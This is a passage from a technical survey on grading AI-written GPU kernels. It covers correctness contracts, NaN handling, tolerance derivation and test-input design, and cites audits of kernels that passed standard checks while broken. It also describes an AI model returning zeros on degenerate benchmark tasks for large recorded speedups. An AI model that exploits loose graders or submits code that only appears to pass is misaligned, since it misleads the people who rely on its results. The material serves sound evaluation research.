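The hand audit is more informative. Shah and Shrestha traced 31 kernels that had passed the standard check but failed their verifier. They judged 16 to be broken and 8 to have real errors whose importance depends on the tolerance. The other 7 fell outside the verifier's scope. One of the broken kernels, a matrix multiplication with a recorded speedup of 4.04×, returned the same memory on every call, so a second call would overwrite the first result. Another returned NaN for an ordinary input of one million. Seven doubtful rejections out of 31 is a lot, though the sample predates some of the filters that removed unsuitable kernels.

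The failure rate also varies between collections. Of 213 kernels from the archive of Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels in NVIDIA's CUDA language, 43 (20.2%) failed a gate unrelated to precision. Most of the 43 failed on new shapes, one gave wrong values on the varied inputs, and none failed the NaN and infinity gate.

### Whether a replacement must pass on NaN

Of the 1,043 tolerance-free failures, 868 involve EXC-01, which scatters NaN and infinities through the input. Without that gate, the tolerance-free failure rate drops from 39.5% to 8.7%, or 229 kernels. Of those, 126 gave different bytes on repeated runs, which a contract that doesn't require determinism would allow. The other 103, or 3.9% of all kernels, reused output memory, caused a GPU error or didn't run. The broader figure depends less on EXC-01, since 42.9% of kernels still violate some requirement without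 it. These include many that return wrong values on finite inputs, though a contract might reasonably exclude inputs as large as a million.

Shah and Shrestha concede that the gate tests behaviour that a kernel's author may never have meant to support. They answer that the reference defines the contract, because each kernel in the collection is offered as a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module. If the module passes NaN on and the replacement returns an ordinary number, the behaviour has changed, even if the change is arguably an improvement.

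Preserving NaN matters in practice because NaN in the output usually means that something went wrong earlier. While Shah and Shrestha were developing their own kernels, NaN exposed two bugs, one of them around step 250 of a training run. A kernel that replaced NaN with an ordinary number would have hidden both.

Many of the failures may come from a difference in conventions. PyTorch's *torch.maximum* returns NaN if either input is NaN, while Triton's maximum function does not pass NaN on by default. An agent that translates one into the other word for word can therefore accidentally change how the code handles NaN. Neither convention is wrong, and PyTorch also has a function, *torch.fmax*, that ignores NaN when the other input is a valid number.

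PyTorch's developers had the same problem in their own compiler, which generates Triton code. Their change, *Fix nan-handling of max and min reductions*, replaced Triton's functions with versions that keep NaN. The code, as it appears in Debian's *triton_helpers.py*, checks whether a value differs from itself, which is true only of NaN. This supports Shah and Shrestha's view of what a replacement must preserve.

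But PyTorch itself doesn't always offer such guarantees. Its linear-algebra functions have no guaranteed behavior on inputs with NaN or infinity, which may even crash the program. In *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, a PyTorch developer notes that the compiler has never guaranteed numerical results identical to ordinary PyTorch's. Other graders are more lenient too. Zhang and colleagues call differences in NaN handling arguable. Li and colleagues leave the comparison unresolved if the reference's output isn't finite, but they fail a submission that returns NaN where the reference returns an ordinary number.

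Shah and Shrestha seem right about operations whose treatment of NaN is documented, such as PyTorch's maximum. For a linear-algebra routine, the reference has no guaranteed NaN behavior for a replacement to preserve. In either case, the agent should be told how its code must handle NaN, or the gate will mostly measure whether the agent guessed an unwritten rule. The 39.5% is therefore a fair estimate of how many kernels depart from their reference under a strict contract, but it probably overstates how many would give wrong results in ordinary use.

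### References that are unfit for grading

A careful contract doesn't help if the reference makes the task trivial. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose correct output is zero for every ordinary input. One replaces every positive number with 0 and then limits the result to between 0 and 1, which turns the negative numbers into 0 as well. Another subtracts the mean from a row that an earlier step has reduced to a single entry. The third normalizes its data to a mean of zero and then computes the mean. GPT-5.5 detected this in all three and returned zeros, for speedups of 235×, 34× and 71×.

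Those submissions are correct, so comparing outputs can't expose them. The problem is in the tasks. Zhang and colleagues looked for other tasks like these by running all 250 references with three random seeds on four versions of the inputs: the originals, the same values tripled, divided by 100, and with their signs reversed. Only these three tasks gave the same output across all seeds in every version, and the team removed them.

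A reference can also vary properly but produce numbers too small for the tolerance to catch errors. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* reports that a submission of all zeros passes 4 of 60 KernelBench tasks at the 16-bit tolerance of 0.01. One of these tasks is a softmax over rows of 393,216 entries. Softmax exponentiates each entry and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials, so each output row adds up to 1 and the average entry here is about 0.0000025. One accepted kernel, which the team considered their best result for two days, had applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 entries, so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1.

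The same team then wrote twelve tasks of their own, and the first draft repeated the mistake. In one task, the largest correct output was only 1.25 times the tolerance. After they rescaled the starting values, the smallest ratio of largest correct output to tolerance across the twelve tasks was 38.9. Computing this ratio for every task takes little effort and would have caught the softmax problem.

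### A sample contract for softmax

The contract below, with illustrative numbers, is for a kernel that will run inside a finished model on three known row lengths. Scores may be as large as 1,000, and the exponential of 89 overflows a 32-bit float, so the kernel has to subtract each row's maximum before exponentiating. In a row of 16,384 equal scores, every correct output is about 0.00006, so the absolute tolerance has to be far smaller than that.

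Rows in which every score is minus infinity need a separate decision. They arise in attention when a mask hides every position, and ordinary softmax returns NaN for them. PyTorch's *Add a private _safe_softmax (#131060)* replaces NaN in the output, but only for use inside attention, and its author worried that this might silently remove other NaNs. The sample contract keeps the ordinary behaviour of returning NaN.

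| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operation | softmax along each row of a matrix |
| Reference | PyTorch's softmax, computed in 64-bit precision on the same inputs |
| Values | any finite score from −1,000 to 1,000, plus NaN and infinities as specified below |
| Shapes | 1 to 65,536 rows of 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 entries; the kernel may specialize for these and must raise an error for any other row length |
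| Number types | 32-bit input, output and running totals; an error for any other input type |
| Tolerance | every finite entry y satisfies \|y − r\| ≤ 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁴ · r, where r is the reference's entry |
| NaN and infinity | a row containing NaN or plus infinity becomes all NaN; a score of minus infinity becomes 0, unless the whole row is minus infinity, which becomes all NaN |
| Side effects | the input stays unchanged, and later calls do not overwrite the output |
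| Determinism | identical bits on repeated runs with the same GPU and software |
| Gradients | none |
| Library calls | PyTorch may allocate memory; the kernel must do all the arithmetic |
| Timing | the measured time covers all the work that produces the output |

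## Comparing with a reference and setting the tolerance

Many verdicts depend on the tolerance in the contract. In Shah and Shrestha's audit, tightening it from 0.01 to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers cut the share of kernels that passed KernelBench's check from 93.7% to 84.6%. It is hard to choose a tolerance that rejects wrong code but accepts code that only rounds differently.

### Why correct programs disagree

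A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) it can hold only even integers. The sum of 16,777,216, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order of the additions:

(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the first line, the computer rounds each total back down to 16,777,216, so both 1s disappear. In the second, it adds the 1s first, and their sum, 2, is large enough to change the total. Both calculations follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic.

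Fast kernels routinely reorder sums, because many threads each add up a share of the terms and then combine their results. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) point out that the same neural network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, or even in repeated runs on one GPU.

Subtraction can turn a difference in the last digit into a large relative error. If the program above goes on to subtract 16,777,216, the two answers become 0 and 2. As Shi (2026) explains in *Beyond atol and rtol*, the rounding error of a sum grows with the size of the terms, but the result can be close to zero when positive and negative terms cancel.

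Rewriting a formula can also change the result. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) gives the example of eˣ/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which are algebraically equal but can differ in floating point. At x = 100, eˣ overflows a 32-bit number, so the first formula returns NaN and the second returns 1. A grader has to reject that kind of difference but accept a reordered sum.

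### Fixed tolerances

Most graders use the same tolerance for every task. Li and colleagues audited six graders in *KernelAudit*, and four of them use 0.01 throughout. Of the other two, KernelBench uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and the last uses 0.00001. So the permitted error on the same 32-bit task can differ by a factor of 1,000 between graders.

Suppose a kernel adds up 4,096 products that are each about 1. The right answer is about 4,096, so a relative tolerance of 0.01 permits an error of about 41. The kernel could skip 40 of the products and still pass. At 0.0001 the permitted error is 0.41, and the kernel would fail if it skipped a single product.

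Checks with wide tolerances are especially likely to miss low-precision arithmetic. Du and colleagues found that KernelBench's check, with a tolerance of 0.01, missed 78.6% of their precision faults but only 8.7% of arithmetic faults such as a plus sign changed to a minus. Most of the missed precision faults stored an intermediate result in 16 bits before producing a 32-bit output, which some contracts would allow. Zhang and colleagues' stricter version of KernelBench catches 8.5 percentage points more of all the faults. Du and colleagues attribute 4.5 of those points to its tighter tolerance and 4.0 to its extra inputs.

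Even a tolerance of 0.01 can be too strict. Du and colleagues found that multiplying the inputs by 300 made a correct kernel fail on sums of 4,096 terms with mixed signs. The rounding error grew with the inputs, but cancellation kept many of the results small, so the permitted error stayed small too. Far larger inputs caused no failures when they all had the same sign, because the permitted error grew with the result.

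Developers often respond to such failures by widening the tolerance. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in vLLM, a system for running language models, failed to detect that a kernel was reading from the wrong memory location, partly because it used tolerances of 0.5 and partly because it compared only a small part of the output.

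### Deriving the tolerance from the arithmetic

Each addition introduces a small rounding error. If all the errors pointed the same way, the total would grow in proportion to the number of terms, N. Usually some are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel and the total grows more like √N, as the distance covered in a random walk does. Shah and Shrestha use this rule for one of their gates:

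tolerance ≈ 4 · ε · √N · scale

Here ε is the gap between 1 and the next number that the format can hold, which is 2⁻²³, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, for 32-bit numbers. The scale is the size of the values involved. For a sum of 4,096 terms, √N is 64, so the tolerance is

4 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ × 64 × scale ≈ 3.05 × 10⁻⁵ × scale

This is about 330 times tighter than 0.01. In the example with 4,096 products of about 1, it permits an error of 0.125 instead of 41.

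Shah and Shrestha compared this threshold with errors they had measured. A correct kernel deviated by 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and a wrong one by at least 2.4 × 10⁻³. The threshold is about 100 times larger than the first figure and about 80 times smaller than the second. A tolerance of 0.01 would have accepted both kernels.

The tolerance should be scaled to the size of the terms rather than the size of the result. When large terms cancel, a tolerance scaled to the result would be so small that it rejects correct code. A tolerance scaled to the terms may then be too wide to detect much, so a grader also needs inputs whose terms don't cancel.

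The square-root rule fails when the same rounding error repeats. Shi describes a kernel that rounds one number to 16 bits and then adds 4,096 copies of it. Each copy is off by 1/512 in the same direction, so the total is off by exactly 8. A bound that assumes independent errors permits only 1.42, so it would reject this kernel even though the kernel worked as intended.

Shi's tool, numoracle, keeps track of such repeated errors and computes a separate tolerance for every output on every input. The tester supplies the reference and a precision plan, which states where the kernel rounds and to which number format but leaves the order of additions open. Shi tried the tool on 13 operators from three kernel libraries:

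- It raised no false alarm in 33,960 runs of correct kernels and harmless variants of them.
- It caught 116 of 124 mutants, while four simpler rules caught between 59 and 83.
- It gave no verdict on 3.7% of runs with deliberately extreme inputs.
- For one of the libraries, a check took a median of 83 times as long as the kernel, but that was still only 5 to 14 milliseconds.

These are the best results for any of the methods discussed here. The main obstacle to using numoracle on AI-written code is the precision plan. An agent might split a long sum into parts and store the partial results in 16 bits, which adds roundings that the plan doesn't include. Numoracle could then reject code that doesn't violate the contract, so the contract has to specify which roundings the agent may add.

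### Measuring the tolerance

A grader can also measure how much rounding error the reference itself makes. Li and colleagues do this separately for each input:

1. Run the reference in 32-bit and in 64-bit precision, giving outputs r and R.
2. For every entry, compute the absolute error d = |r − R| and the relative error d/|R|. (The tool divides by at least 10⁻¹² to avoid dividing by zero.)
3. Take the 99th percentile of each kind of error and multiply it by 4.
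4. Set the absolute tolerance a to the first result or 10⁻⁸, whichever is larger, and the relative tolerance ρ to the second result or 10⁻⁵, whichever is larger.
5. Accept the submission's output k if |k − r| ≤ a + ρ · |r| for every entry.

If step 3 gives a relative tolerance above 10⁻³, the tool gives no verdict. For example, a 99th-percentile error of 5 × 10⁻⁶ leads to a relative tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit. An error of 5 × 10⁻⁴ would lead to a tolerance of 2 × 10⁻³, which is too wide, so the tool gives no verdict. A grader that has to return a pass or a fail needs another way to handle those cases, such as dropping the task or asking a person.

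This method needs no precision plan and no collection of correct kernels. But the factor of 4 is a judgement, not a guaranteed bound, so the grader might reject a correct kernel. For example, a kernel that adds its terms one after another can make larger errors than a reference that adds them in pairs.

Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, measures the errors of kernels already believed to be correct. For each operation and number type, the rule is

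absolute tolerance = 1.5 × 95th percentile of the largest error in each passing test

The new tolerances are often much tighter than the hand-picked ones. For 16-bit attention, the tolerance falls from 0.05 to 0.0000229, a factor of 2,184. Sarkar applied the rule to seven faulty kernels and to correct ones:

| | Hand-picked tolerances | Calibrated tolerances |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs of faulty kernels that failed | 1,805 of 2,467 (73.2%) | 2,034 of 2,467 (82.4%) |
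| Test runs of correct kernels that failed | 0 of 1,882 | 20 of 1,882 (1.1%) |

Calibration helped most with softmax kernels that mishandle the end of a row. For one of them, it raised detection in 16-bit precision from 28% to 66%. It made no difference for a faulty GELU kernel (GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU), which already failed 96% of its 16-bit tests.

The 1.1% false-alarm rate applies to each test, so a grader that ran 20 tests on every submission would reject about one correct submission in five if the false alarms were independent. In practice the false alarms clustered in a few operations, so the grader would reject most correct kernels less often than that and a few of them more often.

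Sarkar also measured false alarms on the same runs used to set the tolerances, all on one GPU model. When Shi applied the same rule to later runs of correct kernels from three libraries, the rule rejected 31% to 41% of them. Shi used PyTorch's own low-precision output as the reference, while Sarkar used a 64-bit reference, which may explain part of the gap. But Shi's other versions of the rule also rejected 23% to 54%.

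Shi also tuned 400 other settings on one library's kernels. Of those that kept false alarms to 1% on every group of inputs, none caught more than 31 of 53 mutants, while numoracle caught 50. Recomputing the tolerance for each input therefore seems clearly better than setting it once. Whatever the method, the grader's author should test it on several correct implementations that add in different orders, using inputs that were not used to set the tolerance.

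### A bug smaller than the tolerance

Vu and Tan (2026), in *RACER*, describe a bug in a kernel for InstanceNorm, an operation that rescales each channel of an image to a mean of zero and a variance of about one. The kernel divides by √(v + c), where v is the variance and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (Programmers usually call this constant ε as well.) The kernel stores s = 1/√(v + c) and later has to recover v from it, to update a running average of the variance. The right formula is

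v = 1/s² − c

The kernel adds c instead of subtracting it, so it gets v + 2c. With c = 10⁻⁵, the effect depends on the size of the variance:

| True variance | Recovered variance | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.002% |
| 0.00001 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 200% |

In the second row, the kernel returns three times the right value. A check with absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01, or even 0.0001, would still accept both rows, because the absolute tolerance alone is larger than the error of about 0.00002. To catch the bug reliably, a grader needs an input with very low variance and an absolute tolerance far below c. If the reference's rounding error is small enough, Li and colleagues' method would catch the bug in both rows. It permits an error of about 0.00001 in the first row and only about 10⁻⁸ in the second, which is 1/2,000 of the actual error.

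The grader also has to compare a number that the error changes noticeably. By default, PyTorch moves its running variance only a tenth of the way towards each new value. If the running variance starts at 1 and the true variance is 0.00001, one update should give 0.900001, and the faulty kernel gives 0.900003. Li and colleagues' method would probably accept the faulty result. If the running variance starts at 0, the faulty result is again three times too large.

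In their introduction, Vu and Tan write that differential testing cannot detect this bug because, on typical inputs, the error is smaller than the tolerance that correct kernels need. They are more careful in their evaluation, where they allow that some concrete test might expose it. The calculation above shows that the introduction's claim is wrong, though the claim holds for ordinary inputs with a loose tolerance. Shi found the same pattern in mutants that misplaced the constant in a similar operation. Numoracle missed them on ordinary inputs but caught every instance when the mean square of a row was close to the constant.

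Vu and Tan also warn that the error can compound over millions of training steps. That seems unlikely here, because an average of values that are each too high by 2c is also too high by 2c, however long training lasts. The bug can still distort the output of a channel with very low variance. If v = c, a trained model that uses the running average divides by √(4c) instead of √(2c), which makes the channel's output 29% too small.

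Vu and Tan's tool Racer compares the two kernels' formulas instead of their numerical outputs, so it needs no tolerance. But it treats arithmetic as exact, and the two formulas that give different floating-point results at x = 100 are equal in exact arithmetic. Browne and colleagues instead prove that two programs agree on 32-bit floating-point numbers, but a kernel with a reordered sum would generally fail that standard, so neither method replaces a numerical comparison.

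### Checking the reference

A reference that runs in low precision can be less accurate than the submission. For one entry of a gradient that Shi examined, the 64-bit answer was 0.00146491. A 16-bit kernel from Liger-Kernel, a library for training language models, returned 0.00146484. PyTorch's 16-bit version returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. A grader that used the PyTorch result as its reference would reject the more accurate kernel. Nearly a quarter of Shi's runs of correct Liger kernels failed under PyTorch's default tolerances, often for this reason.

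The grader should run the reference in higher precision, on the same inputs as the submission. If the submission receives 16-bit inputs, the grader should round the inputs to 16 bits before giving them to the reference, as Shah and Shrestha do. Otherwise the two programs start from different numbers.

Users sometimes want code to match the reference even when the reference is less accurate. Liger's developers changed one kernel to copy a rounding step from the version by Hugging Face, which publishes widely used model code, although their original was more accurate. The contract therefore has to specify whether a submission must match the exact mathematics or the reference's rounding.

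Comparing the reference in working precision with the same reference in 64 bits also reveals tasks that nobody can grade fairly. Du and colleagues found two among KernelBench's 50 whole-network tasks. In one, some outputs reach 10²⁰, and the 32-bit reference differs from the 64-bit version by more than the benchmark's tolerance at 352 positions. In the other, the difference exceeds the tolerance at 9,379 positions and is as large as 0.74. The grader's author should drop such a task or change its inputs.

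A 64-bit run checks the reference's rounding but not its formula. If the InstanceNorm reference also added c, it would still return 0.00003 in 64 bits. Checking the formula requires a second calculation that works differently, such as one that computes the variance directly from the data instead of recovering it from s. Shah and Shrestha built a chain of such checks for a complicated kernel of their own. They compared a simple 64-bit loop that handles one step at a time with a version that works in chunks, then moved on to a 64-bit version of the full calculation, and finally to the GPU kernel. Each version is similar enough to the previous one that a person can find the cause of a disagreement.

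### Mistakes that the submission copies

If the submission and the reference share a mistake, comparing them won't expose it, however tight the tolerance. Hand-written tests can also miss mistakes they share with the code. Vu and Tan list 40 bugs in published kernels that a comparison with an independent reference could have exposed. The existing tests missed some because they contained the same faulty logic as the kernel, and others because they never ran the relevant code or left out a comparison.

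Vu and Tan discuss a bug in vLLM's code for rotary embeddings, which encode a word's position by rotating pairs of numbers. The model paired neighbouring entries of the vector, but the kernel paired entries in the first half with entries in the second. If the reference had used the same pairing as the kernel, the outputs would have matched even on millions of random inputs. A four-entry example worked out by hand from the model's definition would have exposed the bug, because the first entry should pair with the second, but the kernel would pair it with the third.

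An AI agent given only a written specification, without the reference's code, would be less likely to copy the reference's mistakes, but it would have to guess any behaviour the specification leaves out. It is usually better to show the agent the reference and have someone else check the reference against a calculation that the agent never sees.

If that check finds a mistake in the reference after grading has begun, the grader's author should fix it and regrade both the submissions that copied the mistake and those that corrected it. An agent that quietly corrected the mistake may have received a false reject. If the contract required an agent to reproduce the reference, copying the mistake was part of its job and shouldn't count against it when measuring its ability.

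## Choosing the test inputs

Even a tight tolerance catches a fault only if some test input makes the output wrong. Suppose one random input exposes a fault with probability p. The fault then survives k independent draws with probability

(1 − p)^k

| p | Survives 5 draws | Survives 32 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 3.4% | 29 |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2,995 |

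One draw fills a whole tensor, so p depends on how many entries the tensor has. Vu and Tan give the example of hardshrink, which replaces x with 0 if |x| ≤ 0.5 and otherwise returns x unchanged. The version in attorch, one of the kernel libraries they examined, is wrong only at 0.5 and −0.5, which it also returns unchanged.

If the grader picks each entry from 2²⁴ equally spaced numbers between 0 and 1, an entry is exactly 0.5 about once in 16.8 million. A tensor with 10,000 entries then has about a 0.06% chance of exposing the fault, and five draws miss it 99.7% of the time. But the 4,096 × 393,216 matrix in KernelBench's ReLU task would contain about 96 such entries, so a single draw of that size would almost certainly catch it. Vu and Tan attribute seven of their 82 bugs to special values that random generators rarely or never produce. Writing 0.5 and −0.5 into any test tensor by hand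 catches the hardshrink bug on the first run.

### When more draws don't help

If p is zero, more draws don't help. Du and colleagues point out that the inputs between 0 and 1 that hide a missing ReLU also hide a softmax kernel's failure to subtract the row's maximum, because the exponential of a number below 1 can't overflow.

Some operations discard most of the information in their input. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives relu(x − 2) and mean(softmax(x)) as examples from KernelBench. relu(x − 2) is always 0 for inputs between 0 and 1, but a wider range of inputs fixes that. Changing the inputs doesn't help with mean(softmax(x)), because the n entries of a softmax row add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n.

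METR noticed a related problem with losses and averages over large inputs, whose values hardly depend on the random seed. For example, the mean square of a million standard normal numbers nearly always lies between 0.995 and 1.005, so a kernel that always returned 1 would pass at a tolerance of 0.01. METR fixed some of these tasks by randomizing the variance of the inputs. If every input is doubled, the mean square becomes about 4 and that kernel fails. A plain average of numbers centred on zero stays close to zero even when the variance changes, so testing it also requires inputs with a nonzero mean.

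Later steps of a network can hide a fault in an earlier one. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, describe a kernel from the archive of Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer. It should add up 64 numbers in each column, but a loop stops one step early, so it adds only half of them. The network then applies GELU, which returns almost zero for inputs below about −2.7. With KernelBench's inputs, the half-sums mostly fall between −10 and −4, so the right and wrong sums both come out almost zero. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, a twentieth of the tolerance. An input that makes the sums positive would easily expose the fault.

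Biberstein and colleagues built a tool, Dirigo, that searches for such inputs. For one entry of the output, it derives a formula from each program, then uses a solver to find input values on which the formulas differ. They ran it on 6,988 kernels that had passed KernelBench's check. It found 226 that compute the wrong result, and the team confirmed each disagreement by running both programs on the solver's input. It reported another 374 for races, memory errors and similar violations. These counts include many near-duplicates, and 135 of the 226 come from three tasks. Dirigo also timed out on or could not handle 3,047 kernels, and like Vu and Tan's tool it ignores rounding. Still, a grader's author can add each input it finds to that task's tests, which will then catch the same mistake in later submissions.

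### What different inputs found in released kernels

For *KernelMutate*, Li and colleagues tested 838 CUDA kernels from three public collections. They kept each task's original shapes but changed the values, number type and memory layout. No method ran a kernel more than 32 times.

| Test inputs | Kernels flagged |
|---|---|
| 5 ordinary random draws | 177 |
| 32 ordinary random draws | 179 |
| 8 distributions of values, 4 draws each | 289 |
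| 8 kinds of boundary value, such as zeros and extreme magnitudes, 4 draws each | 309 |
| full suite: 21 kinds of values, 16-bit inputs and a changed memory layout | 692 |

Increasing the number of draws from 5 to 32 flagged three more kernels and lost one that had been flagged before. If many of the kernels had faults that each draw exposed with a probability p near 0.1, five draws would have missed more than half of those faults, and 32 would have caught nearly all of them. So on ordinary inputs, these kernels seem to fail either almost every time or almost never. Ouyang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 100 kernels. Boundary values flagged 130 more kernels than ordinary draws did, with the same number of runs.

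The jump to 692 should be read with caution because most of it came from failures on 16-bit inputs. The five draws accepted 548 kernels, flagged 177 and gave no verdict on 113. Of the 548 accepted kernels, 136 failed the full suite on 32-bit inputs, the type they were written for. Another 362 failed only on 16-bit inputs, 359 of them because they didn't run. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the publishers had promised 16-bit support. Counting only failures on 32-bit inputs, the full suite flagged 313 of the 838 kernels, four more than boundary values alone.

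The 136 kernels may not all be wrong either, because Li and colleagues treated every finite 32-bit number as a valid input. One of these kernels computes ReLU correctly but also overwrites the negative numbers in its input, which breaks any contract that forbids side effects. Another handles subnormals differently because it adds 10⁻¹² before taking a square root, and many users would accept that difference.

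### Boundary shapes

Changing the values in a test input can't expose a fault that depends on the input's shape. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* describes an example in a faulty softmax kernel. A softmax kernel in Triton typically loads each row into a block whose size is a power of two. If the row is shorter than the block, the kernel has to fill the remaining places. It should use minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. The faulty kernel uses 0, whose exponential is 1, so each filled place adds 1 to the sum that the kernel divides by.

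For a row of three zeros in a block of four, every output should be 1/3, but the faulty kernel returns 1/4. A row of 256 entries fills its block exactly, so it needs no filler and the output is correct. The kernel failed 0 of 10 tests with regular row lengths and 6 of 10 with boundary lengths.

It probably passed the other four because a row of length 1 needs no filler and large scores hide the error. For the row (5, 5, 5), the kernel returns 0.3326 instead of 0.3333, but for (−5, −5, −5) it returns 0.0066. A good test for this fault therefore combines a length that needs filler with negative scores.

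In *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, Sarkar (2026) compared several ways of choosing inputs on the same collection of ten faulty and 16 correct kernels. Sarkar wrote both papers. For each method, Sarkar ran eight tests on each kernel. The regular sizes were 128, 256 and 512, and the boundary sizes were 1, 3 and 7.

| Test inputs | Tests that faulty kernels failed | Tests that correct kernels failed |
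|---|---|---|
| regular sizes | 64% | 0% |
| mixture of sizes | 71% | 0% |
| boundary sizes | 78% | 0% |
| mixture of sizes, with NaN, infinity or zero in 5% of entries | 94% | 73% |
| mixture of sizes, with extreme values, NaN and infinities | 99% | 94% |

Sarkar's grader failed any output that contained NaN, even if the reference returned the same NaN. Faulty kernels could fail for that reason as easily as correct ones, so the 99% doesn't show that extreme values are good at exposing faults. Until the grader changes, Sarkar recommends using boundary sizes to decide pass or fail and extreme values only for closer review. Extreme values are still usable as test inputs, because Li and colleagues' comparison already accepts NaN wherever both programs return it.

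The percentages are of tests, not kernels, and a grader needs only one failed test to reject a submission. Every faulty kernel failed at least one of its eight tests with the mixture of sizes, but two softmax kernels with padding faults passed all eight with regular sizes.

Testing only boundary sizes would also be a mistake. One faulty attention kernel failed half its tests on the mixture but only a quarter on boundary sizes. The kernel does not divide its scores by √D, where D is the length of the vectors it compares, and this bug has no effect at the boundary size D = 1.

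Test inputs can also differ in memory layout, and *Establishing Best Practices* criticizes KernelBench for never varying it. When PyTorch transposes a matrix, it usually leaves the numbers where they are and changes only the order in which programs step through them. A kernel that expects the entries of a row to be adjacent in memory will read the wrong ones. The contract should specify whether a submission has to handle such inputs.

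### Whether the standard check would pass Sarkar's ten faults

*The Correctness Illusion* reports that all ten faulty kernels pass a standard fixed-shape check. But when Li and colleagues adapted eleven testing methods to the same kernels, every method caught all ten, including one that used five ordinary random draws with tolerances of 0.01.

It helps to work out which inputs would hide each fault at that tolerance.

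| Fault | Inputs that hide it |
|---|---|
| softmax with faulty padding (two kernels) | rows that fill their block |
| GELU without its factor of ½ | numbers for which GELU is below about 0.01 in size |
| SiLU, or x · sigmoid(x), computed with sigmoid(2x) | numbers very close to zero or very far from it |
| RMSNorm, which divides a row by the root of its mean square, without the root | rows with a mean square close to 1 |
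| L2 normalization, which divides a row by the root of its sum of squares, without the root | rows whose squares add up to about 1 |
| leaky ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of 0.01 | non-negative numbers |
| matrix multiplication that overwrites its running total | inner dimension of 1 |
| attention that doesn't divide by √D | D = 1 |
| block-by-block attention that doesn't rescale its running total when the maximum rises | rows whose largest score is in the first block |

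*The Correctness Illusion* lists the standard check's verdicts but not the shapes, values or tolerances it used. The paper attributes the passes to testing a single shape and to an absolute tolerance larger than the error. That explanation is hard to accept for GELU, where the fault doubles every output. Sarkar's companion study also counts against it, because code with any of five of the ten faults (GELU, SiLU, leaky ReLU and the two missing roots) failed every test under every method, including the one that used only regular sizes.

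The five draws in Li and colleagues' version of the check probably covered several shapes rather than one. When they reconstructed the shapes for two tests of the same attention kernel elsewhere in that experiment, they found that the shapes differed with the random seed. That would explain why the five draws caught the padding faults. On *The Correctness Illusion*'s mixture of sizes, the two softmax kernels failed 13 and 10 of 30 tests. At those rates, five draws would catch them with probabilities of 94% and 87%.

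The disagreement therefore doesn't cast doubt on the result about shapes. A convenient fixed size can hide a padding fault, and Li and colleagues' five draws don't show that KernelBench's check, which keeps the shape fixed, would find it. But the broader claim that a standard check passes all ten faults looks wrong for at least five of them, unless the check used an unusually wide tolerance or unhelpful values. None of the eleven methods missed a fault, so the collection is too easy to show which method is best.

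### Combining random and chosen inputs

Du and colleagues built a large pool of inputs for each KernelBench task, recorded which mutants each input caught, and picked the combination that caught the most. Two chosen inputs per task caught 98.0% of the detectable faults, while KernelBench's five random draws caught 83.1%. When the team chose the inputs using half of the mutants and tested them on the other half, the two inputs caught 94.8%. The same rules generated both halves, so the share could be lower for kinds of faults that the rules don't include.

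The best combination was usually one ordinary random tensor plus one or two inputs aimed at particular faults. The targeted inputs can't replace the random one, because ninety mutants failed only on dense random inputs. In a tensor that is mostly zeros, a kernel that reads the wrong position usually reads another zero. Rescaling or negating the random values, as Zhang and colleagues do, isn't enough either, because it doesn't expose faults in shape handling.

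Many targeted inputs are simple. A very large number in the last position exposes a loop that stops one step early. A row of negative numbers exposes a search for the maximum that starts from 0. A row with two equal maxima tests whether a function that should return the position of the maximum returns the right position when there is a tie.

An AI model can write such inputs, and it does better when it knows what to look for. Du and colleagues set a model the task of catching 1,154 mutants that had survived the official inputs:

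| What the model knew | Mutants caught |
|---|---|
| tests may miss subtle bugs | 42.9% |
| the main families of faults, and how large inputs can safely be | 61.0% |
| ten of the actual mutants | 57.3% |

Random inputs of widely varying size caught 21.6%. The model that knew the fault families also had more attempts per task, which may explain some of its lead. The model that saw ten actual mutants tended to write inputs for those and miss others.

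Harsh inputs can make a test reject correct code. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published testing recipe that draws values across six orders of magnitude, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. They therefore ran a correct kernel on every candidate input and discarded any input on which it failed. A grader's author should do the same, preferably with more than one correct kernel.

### An input plan for softmax

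These tests would cover the sample softmax contract, with its three row lengths and its scores from −1,000 to 1,000, reasonably well:

| Scores | Rows × row length | Fault that the test should expose |
|---|---|---|
| standard normal, three random seeds | 64 × each supported length | most errors in arithmetic and indexing |
| uniform from −1,000 to 1,000 | 3 × 4,096 | overflow because the kernel doesn't subtract the maximum |
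| all −1,000 | 1 × 1,024 | a running maximum that starts at 0 |
| all 0, except for 20 in the last position | 1 × 16,384 | a sum that leaves out the last entry |
| one row each with a NaN, a plus infinity and a minus infinity, one row of only minus infinity, and one ordinary row | 5 × 1,024 | wrong special values, or one row affecting another |
| standard normal | 65,536 × 16,384 | memory offsets too large for a signed 32-bit integer |
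| standard normal | 64 × 1,023 and 64 × 1,025 | no error for an unsupported length |
| standard normal, 16-bit | 64 × 1,024 | no error for an unsupported number type |

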